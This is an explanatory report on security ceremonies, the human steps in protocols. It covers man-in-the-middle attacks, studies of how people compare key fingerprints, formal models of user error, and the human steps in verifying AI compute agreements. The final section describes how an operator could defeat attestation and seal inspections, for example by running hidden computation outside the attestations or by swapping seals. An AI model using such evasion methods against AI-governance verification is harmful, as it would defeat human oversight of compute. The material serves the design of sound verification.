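# Carl Ellison's security ceremonies and the human steps in AI verification

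## What a security ceremony is, and how Ellison analysed two

A security ceremony is a computer protocol extended to include the people who take part in it and everything they see, say, carry or decide. In *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (Cryptology ePrint Archive, report 2007/399), the security researcher Carl Ellison explained how to write ceremonies down and look for flaws in them. Engineers had long analysed the messages between computers but left out the person at the keyboard. Ellison held that they could analyse the person's part with much the same techniques. Procedures for verifying AI systems include many human steps, such as an inspector comparing a code on a screen with one on paper, or a manager reading a test report and approving a release.

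### Keys, certificates and the man in the middle

A protocol is a fixed set of messages and rules that computers follow to reach a goal, such as a private connection. Security protocols depend on keys, which are long numbers used to encrypt (scramble) data or to sign it. In public-key cryptography, each party has a public key, which it gives to anyone who asks, and a private key, which it keeps secret. Only the private key can decrypt a message encrypted with the public key, and anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key.

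The difficulty is knowing who owns each key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who introduced public-key cryptography in 1976, imagined a telephone directory with keys in place of phone numbers. Two years later Loren Kohnfelder, in a bachelor's thesis at MIT, proposed signing each line of the directory separately so that copies could circulate, and called the signed line a certificate. The organisations that sign certificates are called certificate authorities. To check an authority's signature, a computer needs the authority's public key, which it has to accept without further proof. A public key that a computer accepts in this way and uses to check other keys is called a root key.

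A man-in-the-middle attack exploits a mistake about whose key is whose. The attacker sits between two parties, poses to each as the other and passes their messages along. Both connections are encrypted, but the attacker reads every message.

Hashes and attestations also matter for AI verification. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and people use it to check whether two copies are identical. An attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity and the software it runs, and it often contains a hash of that software.

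### From home networks to a general method

Ellison's Intel colleague Jesse Walker coined the term "ceremony" in this sense. Ellison used it in his work on Universal Plug and Play (UPnP), a family of standards that let household devices find and control one another over a network. The UPnP Forum, the industry group behind the standards, lists the document *UPnP Security Ceremonies* alongside the security specifications it approved on 15 November 2003. The technology writer Jon Udell (2005) noticed that the document credits Walker and includes the remark "Humans don't have network interfaces."

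The UPnP work dealt with the ordinary task of taking control of a new device. In Ellison's public draft of the standard, *DeviceSecurity:0.93 Service Template* (2003), the manufacturer of a device without a screen prints a password of about six characters and a hash of the device's public key on a label or card. The owner plugs the device in and runs a program called a security console, which presents the password and becomes the device's registered owner. The device ignores every later attempt to take ownership. The password that authorises the takeover therefore passes through a person who reads a label. Ellison expected people to dislike hashes, and told Cover Pages (2003), an online digest of XML standards, that users would name each device themselves and work with that name.

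The 2007 paper turned this experience into a general method. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (October 2007) reproduces the abstract, which contains the definition. Like a protocol, a ceremony has nodes and channels. A node is a human or computer that holds information, receives messages and responds to them. A channel is any path a message takes between nodes, and Ellison included screens, conversations and the handing over of physical objects. In his words, "What is out-of-band to a protocol is in-band to a ceremony." "Out-of-band" describes whatever a protocol's designers assume will happen outside it and so leave unanalysed.

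The definition covers every protocol, every application with a user interface and every workflow. It also raises the standard for security, because a secure ceremony has to withstand con artists as well as technical attacks. Ellison added that some secure protocols lead to ceremonies that nobody can make secure.

Ellison's argument for including people starts from provisioning, which means giving a node the keys or facts it needs before the procedure begins. A cryptographic protocol relies on keys that some node already holds. If a second protocol delivers those keys, it needs keys of its own to tell the right sender from an impostor, and something must have delivered those too. The first delivery of keys therefore cannot be a cryptographic protocol. (Two computers that share nothing can agree on a secret over an open line using Diffie-Hellman key exchange, but the method does not verify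 who is at the other end.) Somebody has to install the key at a factory, carry it across a room on a disk or read its hash aloud over the telephone. A root key is public, so this delivery need not be secret, but it does need an authentic channel, on which an attacker can neither alter messages nor insert their own.

Once people are nodes, the analyst has to describe them as nodes. Ellison's list of what to specify is the same for a person as for a server:

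- its state, meaning what it remembers at a given moment, and the secrets it holds;
- its state machine, the rules that turn a present state and an input into a new state and an output;
- the inputs it can receive and the outputs it can give;
- how long it takes to respond;
- how often it makes errors or fails altogether.

The engineer who wrote a server's software can fill in most of this for the server, but for a person much of it has to be determined by experiment, and the error rates in particular need separate treatment. Even a rough description is useful. "The user remembers the bank's name but not its web address" is a statement about state, and the first of Ellison's two main examples depends on it.

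### The secure connection to the wrong server

HTTPS, the protocol that protects web pages, has two nodes, the user's computer and the server. The ceremony has seven nodes, including those two. Radke, Boyd and colleagues, in *Ceremony Analysis* (2011), redrew Ellison's example as 22 numbered messages. The ceremony's other five nodes are the user, a certificate authority, a registration authority that stands for the human steps between the certificate authority and the user, and two machines belonging to the attacker. One of these machines, the lure, sends a false link, and the other, the relay, sits between the user's computer and the real server.

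| Messages | Path | What travels |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Certificate authority → registration authority → user → user's computer | The root key |
| 4 | Lure → user's computer | The real server's name, paired with the relay's address |
| 5 | User's computer → user | The name only |
| 6 | User → user's computer | A click |
| 7–10 | User's computer ↔ relay | An HTTPS set-up, with a valid certificate for the relay's address |
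| 11–14 | Relay ↔ real server | A second HTTPS set-up |
| 15–16 | User's computer → relay → real server | The request for the page |
| 17–19 | Real server → relay → user's computer → user | The login page |
| 20–22 | User → user's computer → relay → real server | The password |

The root key arrives safely and works as intended. In message 8 the relay presents a certificate, genuinely signed by the authority, that ties the relay's address to its key. The computer checks the signature against the root key, finds that the address in the certificate matches the address in the link, and continues. The addresses match because the link itself pointed to the relay. HTTPS then runs correctly on each side of the relay. Between messages 21 and 22 the relay decrypts the password, keeps a copy and encrypts it again for the real server.

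The user, who wanted a particular bank or shop and knew it by name, was the only node that could have noticed the fraud. But the computer received a name and an address in message 4 and passed on only the name in message 5, so the user never received the address, which would have exposed the fraud.

An obvious repair is to display the address as well, but Ellison again asked about provisioning, this time whether anyone had told the user beforehand which address belongs to which name. If not, the user has no way to check the address on the screen and can only accept it. A dispute from 2002 shows that this can trouble even experts. In a mailing-list exchange with the security engineer Eric Rescorla, Ellison (2002), in *CFP*, complained about the online store of Palm, a maker of handheld computers. The page carried Palm's logos and sat at a Palm address, but another company, Modus Media, ran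 it and held the certificate. Ellison called this a man in the middle, because no certificate from Palm gave Modus Media authority to trade in its name. Rescorla replied that the certificate showed precisely that the holder was entitled to use the Palm address. He was right about the certificate, but a shopper wants to know whether Palm stands behind the sale, and a company hired by Palm could look the same to the shopper as an impostor.

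Certificate authorities later offered "extended" certificates with more information about the site's owner. Radke and colleagues asked people to log the reasons for their security decisions during a week of web use, and no participant based a decision on the new information. The study relied on people's own accounts, and browsers have changed since, but the result suggests that showing information on a screen doesn't ensure that the person takes it in.

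### The eight John Wilsons

Ellison's second example is signed and encrypted e-mail. The attacker uses an address almost identical to that of someone the victim knows. Because the attacker controls the address, a certificate for it can be valid, and the victim's mail program will report a good signature. If the victim then sends a confidential reply, the program encrypts it with the attacker's key, so the attacker can read it even though the cryptography works correctly, as in the HTTPS example.

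The same failure occurs without any attacker. Ellison described a company directory of 70,000 people, eight of whom were named John Wilson. Ellison (2002) identified the company as Intel in *PKI*, an e-mail to a journalist. Its computer department had given each of the eight a unique name in the directory, for example by adding a middle initial, but colleagues kept writing to the wrong one. Ellison reported that 1% of one day's mail was meant for another John Wilson. One day's sample is too small to give a general rate of error, but it shows that unique names had not solved the problem. The same confusion occurred outside the office in August 2001, when an airline agent gave one of the Intel John Wilsons a boarding pass that belonged to another John Wilson on the same flight.

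A certificate does little to help here, because it ties a key to a name, and the name does not tell the reader which person holds the key. Ellison wrote that names stop identifying people once about 1,000 are certified, but he gave no calculation for that figure. He also noted that the recipient of a signed message is worse off than someone browsing the directory, because the recipient sees only one John Wilson and cannot compare him with the others to find the closest match. More detail in the certificate would help some readers, but a colleague needs the man's department, a neighbour needs his street, and someone who shared a hospital room with him needs to know about his stay there. Ellison concluded that a certificate with enough detail for everyone would be a dossier that nobody could decently publish.

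Ellison conjectured that people confuse names that any computer would tell apart because they compare loosely. A program compares two strings character by character and rejects the pair at the first difference. A person gathers evidence, such as a familiar first name, the right company and a plausible subject, and stops looking once enough of it agrees. If he is right, people don't read the middle initial because they have already decided, and an attacker can succeed by supplying the parts that people look at. The conjecture explains both the near-identical address and the misdirected mail, but neither case proves it. A hurried sender could also misdirect mail by clicking on the wrong line of the directory, without comparing anything. Ellison left the definitive work to experimental psychologists and cognitive scientists.

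The conjecture matters for any procedure in which a person compares two hashes. A designer may write "the operator checks that the values match" and imagine the operator comparing every character, as a program would. If Ellison is right, the operator may check only the first and last few characters, and an attacker who can produce a file whose hash matches in those positions will get the file accepted.

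### Writing a ceremony down

Both analyses follow the same procedure:

1. List the nodes, and count every person separately from the computer that he or she uses.
2. List every message between them, including the provisioning that took place long before the procedure began.
3. At each point where a node makes a decision, ask whether it has received the facts it needs, and through which channel.

The flaws appear in the third step. In the HTTPS ceremony, the user decides at message 6 based on a name without an address. In the e-mail ceremony, the sender decides based on a name that eight people share. The UPnP label works better. An owner can tell which of several new devices on the network is the one on the shelf by comparing the hash on its label with the hash in the console, and a neighbour on the same network cannot change the label. However, the owner may still compare the hashes loosely.

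Radke and colleagues added some checks. The analyst should confirm that identities and other critical information pass from one protocol to the next, because a necessary fact can be lost between protocols even when each one is sound. If a person can reach a goal only by going through a security decision, the analyst should expect the person to go through it.

Radke and colleagues also advised rereading any mathematical proof of security for what it assumes about people, and tried this on a login protocol that Sebastian Gajek and colleagues had proved secure in 2008. The proof covered the user as well as the machines. The user types the server's address, the server sends back a picture that only the two of them should know, and the user enters a password only after recognising it. Radke's team found several ways around the proof. On a slow connection, a user may type the password before the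 picture appears. An attacker can send a grey box with a red cross, which many people would take for a loading fault. The most damaging flaw is that nobody has told the user to expect a picture, so an attacker can ignore the protocol and show an ordinary login page. Gajek's team had modelled how the user recognises the picture, but their proof left out the provisioning that would make the user wait for it.

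### Where does a ceremony end?

If a ceremony includes everything that people see and do, an analyst can always add another node. This problem appears in Ellison's own example. Radke and colleagues, who redrew its diagram, remark that the delivery of the root key has many more links than they show, and that they left out how the real server and the relay first obtained their keys.

They took the objection further with Opera Mini, a web browser for phones with little computing power. When the user requests a bank's page, the phone sends the request over Opera's own encrypted connection to a server at Opera, the browser's maker. That server opens an HTTPS connection to the bank, decrypts the page, compresses it and sends it to the phone. The user's password passes through the same server on its way to the bank and is briefly readable there. Opera stated on a help page that this arrangement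 could not provide encryption all the way from the phone to the bank. But the browser displayed a padlock, which in other browsers meant that nobody in between could read the traffic. In the week-long study, most participants had relied on the padlock when deciding whether to use a bank or a shop.

Nothing was wrong with either connection on its own. The padlock was a fair signal on a desktop computer but became misleading on a phone. Radke and colleagues concluded that every new context of use is a new ceremony and needs a new analysis. Since people find uses that no designer foresaw, the analysis will always lag behind. Their example was a smart-card driving licence, whose designers cannot analyse a customer showing it to a business that has not yet thought of asking for it. Ceremony analysis therefore offers a weaker guarantee than a proof about a protocol, which aims to hold however people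 use the protocol.

This limitation is real, but protocol analysis has it too, in a less visible form. The designers of HTTPS also relied on users knowing the right address, and that assumption appeared nowhere in the protocol. A thesis from Royal Holloway, University of London, *Towards a multidisciplinary framework for the design and analysis of security ceremonies*, argues that ceremonies make a protocol's assumptions an explicit part of the model, where an analyst can study what happens when one of them fails. Radke and colleagues proposed a working answer to the limitation, which was to list the intended uses first and analyse each one. They compared the result to a safety case, the structured argument engineers use to justify a critical system for a stated use. A phone browser would then have been a separate entry, and somebody would have had to ask what its padlock meant.

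Bella and Coles-Kemp (2011), in *Seeing the full picture*, offered a way to state how much of a ceremony an analysis covers. They divided the ceremony into layers, from the programs that exchange encrypted messages, through the operating system and the screen, to the person and finally the society that shapes the person's habits. An analyst can stop at the screen and say so, but the layers provide no rule for where to stop, and the outermost has no boundary. A reader of the Shostack + Friends Blog had already complained in 2007 that Ellison's plan to model individual minds ignored their social context, in effect asking for a wider analysis.

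The choice of boundary matters more when an analyst finds a ceremony secure than when the analyst finds a flaw, because a finding of security covers only the nodes and messages that the analyst included. A flaw found inside the boundary is also a flaw in the larger ceremony, unless something outside supplies the missing fact. For example, adding nodes to the HTTPS ceremony does not protect the user unless one of them gives the user the bank's real address.

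## How to allow for human error in a ceremony

The analysis of a ceremony depends on how the analyst expects the people in it to behave. Ellison offered two models of a person. One is a probabilistic state machine, which may respond to the same input in several ways, each with its own probability. The other is a machine that responds correctly except for errors at a given rate. The first model can represent more, for example that a hurried user presses "OK" more often than a wary one, but it requires an estimate of every probability. The second needs only one number, but it doesn't specify what mistakes the person makes. This matters because some mistakes only waste time and others let an attacker in.

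Ellison put the error rate of one human decision at 0.01. An attacker who guesses at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If a ceremony relies on both the key and the decision, the decision accounts for practically all of the risk, so a longer key will not help. Ellison's 0.01 was an illustration, not a measurement, but his comparison would hold even if the figure were far off.

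Adding a second check lowers the chance of failure from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 only if the two errors are independent. In general, the chance that both checks fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. Suppose two employees look at the same misleading screen, and whatever fools one of them fools the other half the time. The chance that both fail is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, fifty times the figure for independent errors. Even with full independence, it would take 20 checks that each fail with probability 0.01 to match the key.

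### Redesigning the step

A designer who finds a decision that people are likely to get wrong can change what they see, change who decides, or remove the decision, but each option has a drawback.

Removing unsecured information from the screen leaves the person with only the facts that the computer has verified. In the HTTPS example, the attacker could rely on a familiar name that nothing had tied to the address. But the rule would also remove nearly everything on a web page, because that content comes from whoever runs the page, and people want most of it. The rule therefore suits a small dedicated display better than a browser.

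Ellison also proposed a "meaningful ID", an identifier that brings the right person or thing to mind for the particular user who reads it. When eight colleagues share a certified name, for example, the user can instead recognize the right one by a nickname from their own address book. Somebody must first attach the nickname to the right key, and must repeat this for every user, since one person's nickname for John Wilson means nothing to the next. Meaningful IDs also don't help users identify strangers.

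Adding checks takes time, and people who see the same check every day stop attending to it. Requiring several people to check, as the EU's AI Act does for some uses of biometric identification, adds labor costs and delay, and each may be less careful because others are checking too. Removing the human decision works only if a computer has the facts the person was supposed to supply. It fails, for example, when the missing fact is which bank a user has in mind.

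Ellison gave two examples of ceremonies that work well. One is loading keys into the cryptographic modules that banks use. Banks usually split such a key into parts and give each to a different officer. The officers enter their parts separately, and the module combines them. If the parts are random numbers that the module adds together bit by bit, one part alone reveals nothing about the key. Nobody has to judge whether a name or web address looks right. If an officer mistypes a part, the resulting key normally won't work, and the bank will notice.

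The other example is the Clipper phone, a 1990s device for encrypting telephone calls. Two phones agree on a key over the open line, and each then displays a few hexadecimal digits (0–9 and A–F) computed from that key. The callers read the digits to each other. A man in the middle has to agree on a separate key with each caller, so the two displays will normally differ. The callers' voices serve as the authentic channel, provided that each caller knows the other's voice and nobody can imitate it. Synthetic speech has since made imitation easier.

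The chance that *k* hexadecimal digits match by accident is 16⁻ᵏ, which for four digits is 1 in 65,536. An attacker can improve these odds by agreeing on a key with one caller, then trying different secret values for the other connection until the digits match. After *n* tries, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − 16⁻ᵏ)ⁿ. For four digits and 65,536 tries, that is about 63%, and a modern computer can make that many tries in seconds.

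Later designs closed this gap without lengthening the code. Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, describe ZRTP, a protocol for encrypted internet calls. One side first commits to its public value by sending a hash of it, and reveals the value only after receiving the other side's. An attacker therefore has to choose their own values before they can compute either set of digits, and gets one guess per call. One calling app built on ZRTP showed its users two words, such as "quota holiness", which carry 16 bits, the same as four hexadecimal digits.

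### How well people compare codes

All of this assumes that the callers actually compare the digits and do so correctly. The main experiments on this concern key fingerprints, which are short hashes of public keys.

Dechand and colleagues recruited 1,047 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants judged whether a code on a business card matched a code on a phone. Each made 40 comparisons, not counting practice and attention tests, and four were attacks. The false codes agreed with the true ones at the beginning, at the end and in half of the middle, for a total of 80 bits out of 112. The team, like Ellison in his conjecture, suspected that people compare codes loosely. Finding a near-match also takes far fewer tries than finding an exact one. The team calculated that 2⁴⁹ tries give a 66% chance of finding a near-match, whereas an exact match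 would take on the order of 2¹¹² tries.

| Format of the code | Attacks missed | Mean time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 10.4% | 11.2 s |
| Unrelated words (PGP list) | 8.8% | 13.0 s |
| Letters and digits (Base32) | 8.5% | 10.2 s |
| Digits only | 6.3% | 10.6 s |
| Unrelated words (common in film subtitles) | 5.7% | 8.7 s |
| Generated sentences | 3.0% | 12.3 s |

Sentences did significantly better than every other format except the subtitle words, where the difference could be due to chance. Even the best format had an error rate three times Ellison's 0.01.

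Ordinary users probably miss more attacks than these rates suggest. The participants knew that their task was to compare codes, and the analysis left out anyone who missed an obvious mismatch. In a pilot, people who met frequent attacks became much better at detecting them, and real attacks are far rarer than one in ten. The rates also vary between samples. In a follow-up with 400 new participants, which tested how to space the characters, people missed 6.8% of attacks on hexadecimal codes in groups of four, compared with 10.4% for the same layout in the main experiment. The difference may be chance, since one sample had 236 attacks and the other 479, but a designer who had seen only one of the two figures would not have known about it. Spacing changed how fast people worked but had no significant effect on how many attacks they missed.

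*Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) reports a harsher test. Its 661 participants compared fingerprints in one of several formats, some of them pictures, and faced a simulated attack. In the best configuration 6% of attacks succeeded, and in the worst 72%, so the design of the code and the screen can change the error rate by a factor of twelve.

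An error rate for comparing key fingerprints leaves out the many users who never compare them. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (2021) describes an earlier test of the messaging app Signal in which 21 of 28 computer science students failed to verify their contact's key. It also describes similar studies of WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram in which participants did not know they needed to verify keys.

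### Making the habit safe

If people act out of habit, a designer can try to arrange the ceremony so that the habit does no harm. *Conditioned-safe Ceremonies and a User Study of an Application to Web Authentication* (Karlof, Tygar and Wagner, 2009) builds on this idea using research on industrial accidents, in particular the "forcing function", which stops a person from continuing until they have done the safe step.

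Karlof, Tygar and Wagner's test case was the registration of a computer with a website. Some banks recognised a customer's usual computer and asked for extra proof when the customer logged in from a new one, often through challenge questions such as a pet's name. A fake site can ask the same questions, and a customer who is used to answering them will answer again. In *A User Study Design for Comparing the Security of Registration Protocols*, they compared this method with a link sent by e-mail. A customer who clicks the link out of habit opens the real site and registers his or her own computer, which doesn't help the attacker. The attacker has to persuade the customer to do something unfamiliar, such as copying the link into the fake page.

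The study had 200 participants. Karlof and colleagues ran it outside the laboratory, concealed its purpose and tried to give people a sense of real risk, because volunteers who know they are in a security experiment behave more carefully than they would at home. Under simulated attack, e-mail registration was significantly more secure than challenge questions. This is evidence about only these two designs, and e-mail registration is still vulnerable because anyone who can read the customer's e-mail can register a computer.

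### When the person's own computer is compromised

Some ceremonies fail no matter how careful the user is. An inattentive user and a compromised computer are separate problems, and Schläpfer (2016) analysed them separately in *Secure End-to-End Communication in Remote Internet Voting*. This section discusses the computer first because it determines what even a perfect user can achieve.

Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, considered a person who wants to communicate with an honest server through a computer that the attacker controls. The person can read, type, compare messages and make up random values, but cannot encrypt or sign anything unaided. There may also be a trusted device, which the attacker does not control. They worked out every arrangement of links between these four nodes and proved which ones allow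 secure communication. The conditions for messages from the person to the server are as follows.

| Goal | Links required |
|---|---|
| Send any message in secret | The person can enter it on the trusted device, and the device has some path to the server |
| Send any message so that nobody can alter it | The person has some path to the server; the person and the device have a link in at least one direction; the device can both receive and send |
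| Send one of a few agreed messages, secret and unaltered | The person can read from the device and has a path to the server, or can enter something on the device and the device has a path to the server |

The path may run through the compromised computer. If the person has no link to a trusted device, no protocol can achieve any of these goals. All the person's messages then go through the attacker's machine, which can produce anything the person could, because the person has no secret and cannot do cryptography. The one exception is a person who already shares secrets with the server. Basin's team considered this case marginal because each secret works only once and most people would have to read it off a sheet of paper, which would then be the trusted device.

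Code voting uses such a sheet. Before an election, the authority sends each voter a private list with a random code beside each candidate. The voter types the chosen candidate's code into an ordinary computer, and the authority looks it up. The code does not reveal the candidate to the computer, and the computer cannot switch the vote because it does not have the other codes.

The second row of the table covers a small device with a display and no keypad. The user types a payment into the computer, which passes it to the device. The device displays the payment and a short code, computed from the payment and a key it shares with the server. The user types the code into the computer, which sends both to the server. The computer can read the payment but cannot send the server a different one from the one displayed, because the code would not match. This protection depends on the user checking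 that the device shows the intended payment. A user who copies the code without checking will approve whatever payment the computer has substituted.

### Formal models of fallible people

Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, took up that user. They defined a human error as any departure from the person's part in the protocol, whatever the cause, and described four kinds of people:

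- an infallible person, who follows the protocol exactly;
- a skilled person, who knows the protocol but makes a limited number of slips;
- an untrained person, who may do anything at all, including whatever the attacker suggests;
- a rule-based person, who is untrained except for a few rules that he or she never breaks.

Their case studies left out the skilled person and used four kinds of rule: never reveal a certain type of information, reveal it only to one named recipient over a confidential channel, never accept a certain type of information from others, and always compare a certain type of message with what you already know. They then gave the models to Tamarin, a program that searches for a proof that a protocol meets its goal or for an attack on it.

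The first case was MP-Auth, a login protocol for people whose computer may be compromised. The user carries a trusted device that already holds the server's public key, and is supposed to enter the password only there. Tamarin proved the login secure for an infallible person but found an attack on an untrained one, who may type the password into the computer. The login was secure again if the person followed just one rule, to enter the password only on the device.

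Approving a transaction was harder to protect. The device displays the transaction and the user presses OK, which an untrained user does without reading. No combination of the four kinds of rule prevented the attack, because none of them connects pressing the button with looking at the display. Basin's team replaced the button with a random code, shown next to the transaction, that the user has to type in. This is a forcing function, because the user must look at the display to find the code. An untrained user still copies the code and ignores the transaction, but following the comparing rule is now enough to keep a user safe.

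The team then compared six login methods that use a phone or similar device, extending most of them so that they could also confirm a message such as a payment. The results for confirming a message were:

| Method | Infallible person | Untrained person | Person who always compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoolproof: the message is entered on the phone, which signs it | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Cronto, Google 2-Step, one-time code by text message | Secure | Attack | Secure |
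| MP-Auth with an OK button | Secure | Attack | Attack |
| MP-Auth with a code to type | Secure | Attack | Secure |
| Sound-Proof: phone and computer compare background noise | Attack | Attack | Attack |

An earlier comparison rated Cronto and Phoolproof equal in every category of security. They differ when the model allows for human error, though neither is better at everything. Cronto shows the server that the person is taking part in the current login, even if that person is untrained, while Phoolproof shows only that the phone is taking part.

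Other researchers have automated the search for mistakes. Quamara and Viganò (2025), in *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, studied an AI receptionist designed for the Rome headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. The receptionist is a kiosk with an animated figure and a chatbot. A visitor scans a booking code, receives an e-mail and clicks the link in it to get a second code, which opens the turnstile. A program called X-Men takes a description of this ceremony and generates versions in which the visitor skips, adds or reorders steps, or replaces one message with another. It also adjusts the kiosk's responses to fit, and Tamarin checks each version against three security goals.

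The goals fail even though the model includes no attacker. A visitor with several bookings may click the link from the wrong one. A visitor who scans the booking code again instead of clicking the link may be let through, because the kiosk accepts steps out of order. Someone with two bookings may start two runs at once and be authenticated twice. These examples are more reliable than the paper's overall tally, which lists several skipped steps as attacks even though, by the paper's own account, an unfinished ceremony does not violate the goals. The analysis also assumes that the kiosk works correctly, so it does not cover mistakes by the chatbot.

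When people can make several mistakes at once, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* (Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann, 2022) handles this by ordering combinations of four types of human misbehaviour by strength and checking them one by one. The paper applies the method to bottle-deposit refund machines to show which combinations a design can tolerate.

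### Fatal errors and frequent errors

These models show that an error breaks a ceremony's security, but none of them includes the probability that a user will make it. A designer with a limited budget wants to know whether one user in ten makes the error or one in a million. Quamara and Viganò reply that statistical methods need data from each application and may still give no definite guarantee, whereas a proof covers every case in the model.

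The reply is convincing when an attacker can choose whom to attack and try again. If each person errs with probability 0.01, independently of the others, an attacker who approaches 100 people has a 63% chance of finding one who errs, and with 1,000 people success is almost certain. A low error rate then protects the average user but not the organisation. The reply is also convincing when a design is secure even when an untrained person uses it, as Phoolproof is for confirming messages. Nobody then needs to know how often people fail to compare, because the design's security doesn't depend on it.

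Strict worst-case analysis is much weaker when every available design depends on the person doing something right, which is common. Basin and colleagues point out that no protocol can keep a secret that an untrained person knows, since the attacker can ask for it. A strict worst-case analysis therefore rejects every password and doesn't help in choosing between two ways of using one. The same difficulty arises when people compare codes. In the formal model, a hexadecimal code and a generated sentence are the same message, and a person who follows the comparing rule never misses a mismatch in either. In the experiment by Dechand and colleagues, people missed 10.4% of attacks with hexadecimal codes and 3.0% with generated sentences.

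The formal result still helps decide what to measure. It identifies the one or two steps in a long procedure where a mistake would defeat the ceremony. An experiment can then concentrate on those steps, preferably with attacks rare enough that participants have stopped expecting them.

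## Human steps in AI attestation and inspection

Suppose one state, the operator, runs a data centre and has promised a rival, the verifier, that its servers will run only an agreed program, such as one that refuses to load unapproved AI models. Attestation can supply part of the evidence the verifier needs to check this promise. When a server starts, its chip computes a hash of the software the server loads. The verifier's checking machine then sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs a statement containing the number and the hash. The number shows that the statement is new. The checking machine tests the signature with the chip maker's root key and compares the hash with the expected one.

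This protocol has two nodes, the chip and the checking machine. The ceremony adds the people who decide which hash to expect, which root key to accept and what a match means. The example below is invented and combines steps from published proposals for verifying AI agreements. The proposals contain no ceremony analysis, so the use of Ellison's terms, here and in the comparisons that follow, is this report's interpretation.

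### The procedure as a ceremony

| Step | Channel | Facts the person needs | Likely error | How it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | Source files on the reviewer's own computer | The agreed rules, and every file and setting that affects them | Missing a flaw or a setting | Perhaps never, because flawed code has a valid hash too |
| Build the program | Files sent to a build machine | The exact compiler, libraries and build scripts | Using a different version | The two sides' hashes differ, if both sides build |
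| Record the hash | Screen to paper or file | Which version both sides approved | Recording an older version's hash | Up-to-date servers fail and outdated ones pass |
| Carry the hash to the checking machine | A courier with a document or memory stick | The true hash, from a separate source | Accepting a substitute | A second copy disagrees |
| Accept the chip maker's root key | A download, or delivery by hand | The key's hash, from a separate source, and whether the maker certifies only real chips | Accepting a false key, or trusting a dishonest maker | Genuine chips fail against a false key; a dishonest maker leaves no sign |
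| Examine seals and serial numbers | Sight, touch and photographs | An authentic list of servers and seals | Overlooking a broken seal, or using an altered list | A later visit may find the seal; an altered list hides it |
| Read the result | The checking machine's screen | How many servers should have answered, and what the check covers | Taking a pass for some servers as a pass for all | The number of answers differs from the number of servers |
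| Report it | A call or signed message home | Agreed wording, and a line that the operator cannot alter | Reporting "compliant" after a partial check | The recipient asks how many servers the inspector checked |

Some of these errors are inconvenient but safe. If a clerk mistypes one character of the hash, no program will match it, so every server will fail the check and somebody will look for the cause. Recording the hash of last month's version is worse, because servers still running that version will pass even if it has a flaw that the new version fixed.

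Reviewers can read every line of the code and still miss something that the hash leaves out. If a start-up option can switch off a safeguard, and the chip does not include that option in the hash, the operator can change the option and the hash will still match. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this danger in an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. Gloria Z (2026) points to the audit in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post about trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas of a chip that make such attestations possible.

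The reviewers approve source code, but the servers run the program compiled from it. With a reproducible build, both sides can compile the same source and get identical files, so neither has to trust the other's build machine. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still unusual and that developers often rely on a trusted build service instead, which would give two rival states one more party to trust. Staff who see harmless differences between builds could also learn to dismiss mismatches.

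The hash, like a root key, has to arrive unaltered but need not be secret. A program should make the comparison on arrival, because people who compare codes by eye sometimes accept two that differ slightly. A person still has to give the program the right two values.

Ellison argues that no cryptographic protocol can perform the first delivery in provisioning, and accepting the root key is a delivery of this kind. If the root key were false, genuine chips would soon fail the check. A genuine key whose owner cooperates with the operator is a harder problem. Gloria Z calls the origin of chip keys the most difficult part of this hardware to accept. Anyone who can certify a chip key can, in principle, produce valid attestations for any software without having the chip.

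A valid attestation may also cover less than an inspector thinks. The software that manages a server can start a second, isolated session beside the attested one and run something else in it. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1% of that capacity stays outside the attestations, the hidden part performs 10¹⁷ operations a second. In 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months, it reaches 10²⁴ operations, a threshold in a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. An inspector who saw only valid attestations would need other evidence, such as the site's power use, to notice the hidden computation.

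The channel for the inspector's report home is also a problem, because the operator will want to be sure that the report carries no secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), consider letting a person who has examined secret material send out a single bit per judgement, meaning compliant or not. They mention using a flag that observers can see from far outside the building. A flag protects the operator's secrets but cannot show that the inspector checked only 20 servers, so the sender and recipient have to agree beforehand on what it covers.

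### Two hundred seals

Servers are sealed partly because attestation may not reveal that somebody has opened one and attached a device to the wires between its processor and memory. In an invented example, a data centre has 200 sealed servers, one seal is broken, and an inspector who looks at that seal has a 1% chance of missing the break.

- If the inspector checks all 200 seals, the chance of finding the broken one is 0.99, or 99%.
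- If the inspector checks 20 at random, the chance is 20/200 × 0.99 = 0.099, or 9.9%.

Training the inspector to be more careful would hardly improve the second figure, since even a perfect inspector would find the broken seal only 10% of the time. Repeated visits help if the seal stays broken and the inspector draws a new sample each time. The chance of finding it within *n* visits is 1 − 0.901ⁿ, which exceeds 50% at the seventh visit and 90% at the twenty-third.

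Sampling detects large violations much more reliably than small ones. If the operator has broken 20 of the 200 seals, a random sample of 20 finds at least one broken seal about 89% of the time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable check against secretly training a large model, which needs many servers, but a poor check against a single spying device.

All these figures hold only if the list of genuine seals is accurate. Suppose the operator opens a server, fits a new seal and adds its number to the list. The inspector then sees an intact seal with a matching number and may never find the replacement, even by checking all 200. A second inspector with the same list would make the same mistake, so the two checks are not independent. The remedy is better provisioning, in which the verifier's own people record the seals on the day they attach them and keep the record where the operator cannot change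 it. Harack and colleagues mention a cheap method for identifying chips that uses glitter in glue and photographs. The glitter pattern is hard to copy, but the photograph is useful only if the verifier can be sure it is the original.

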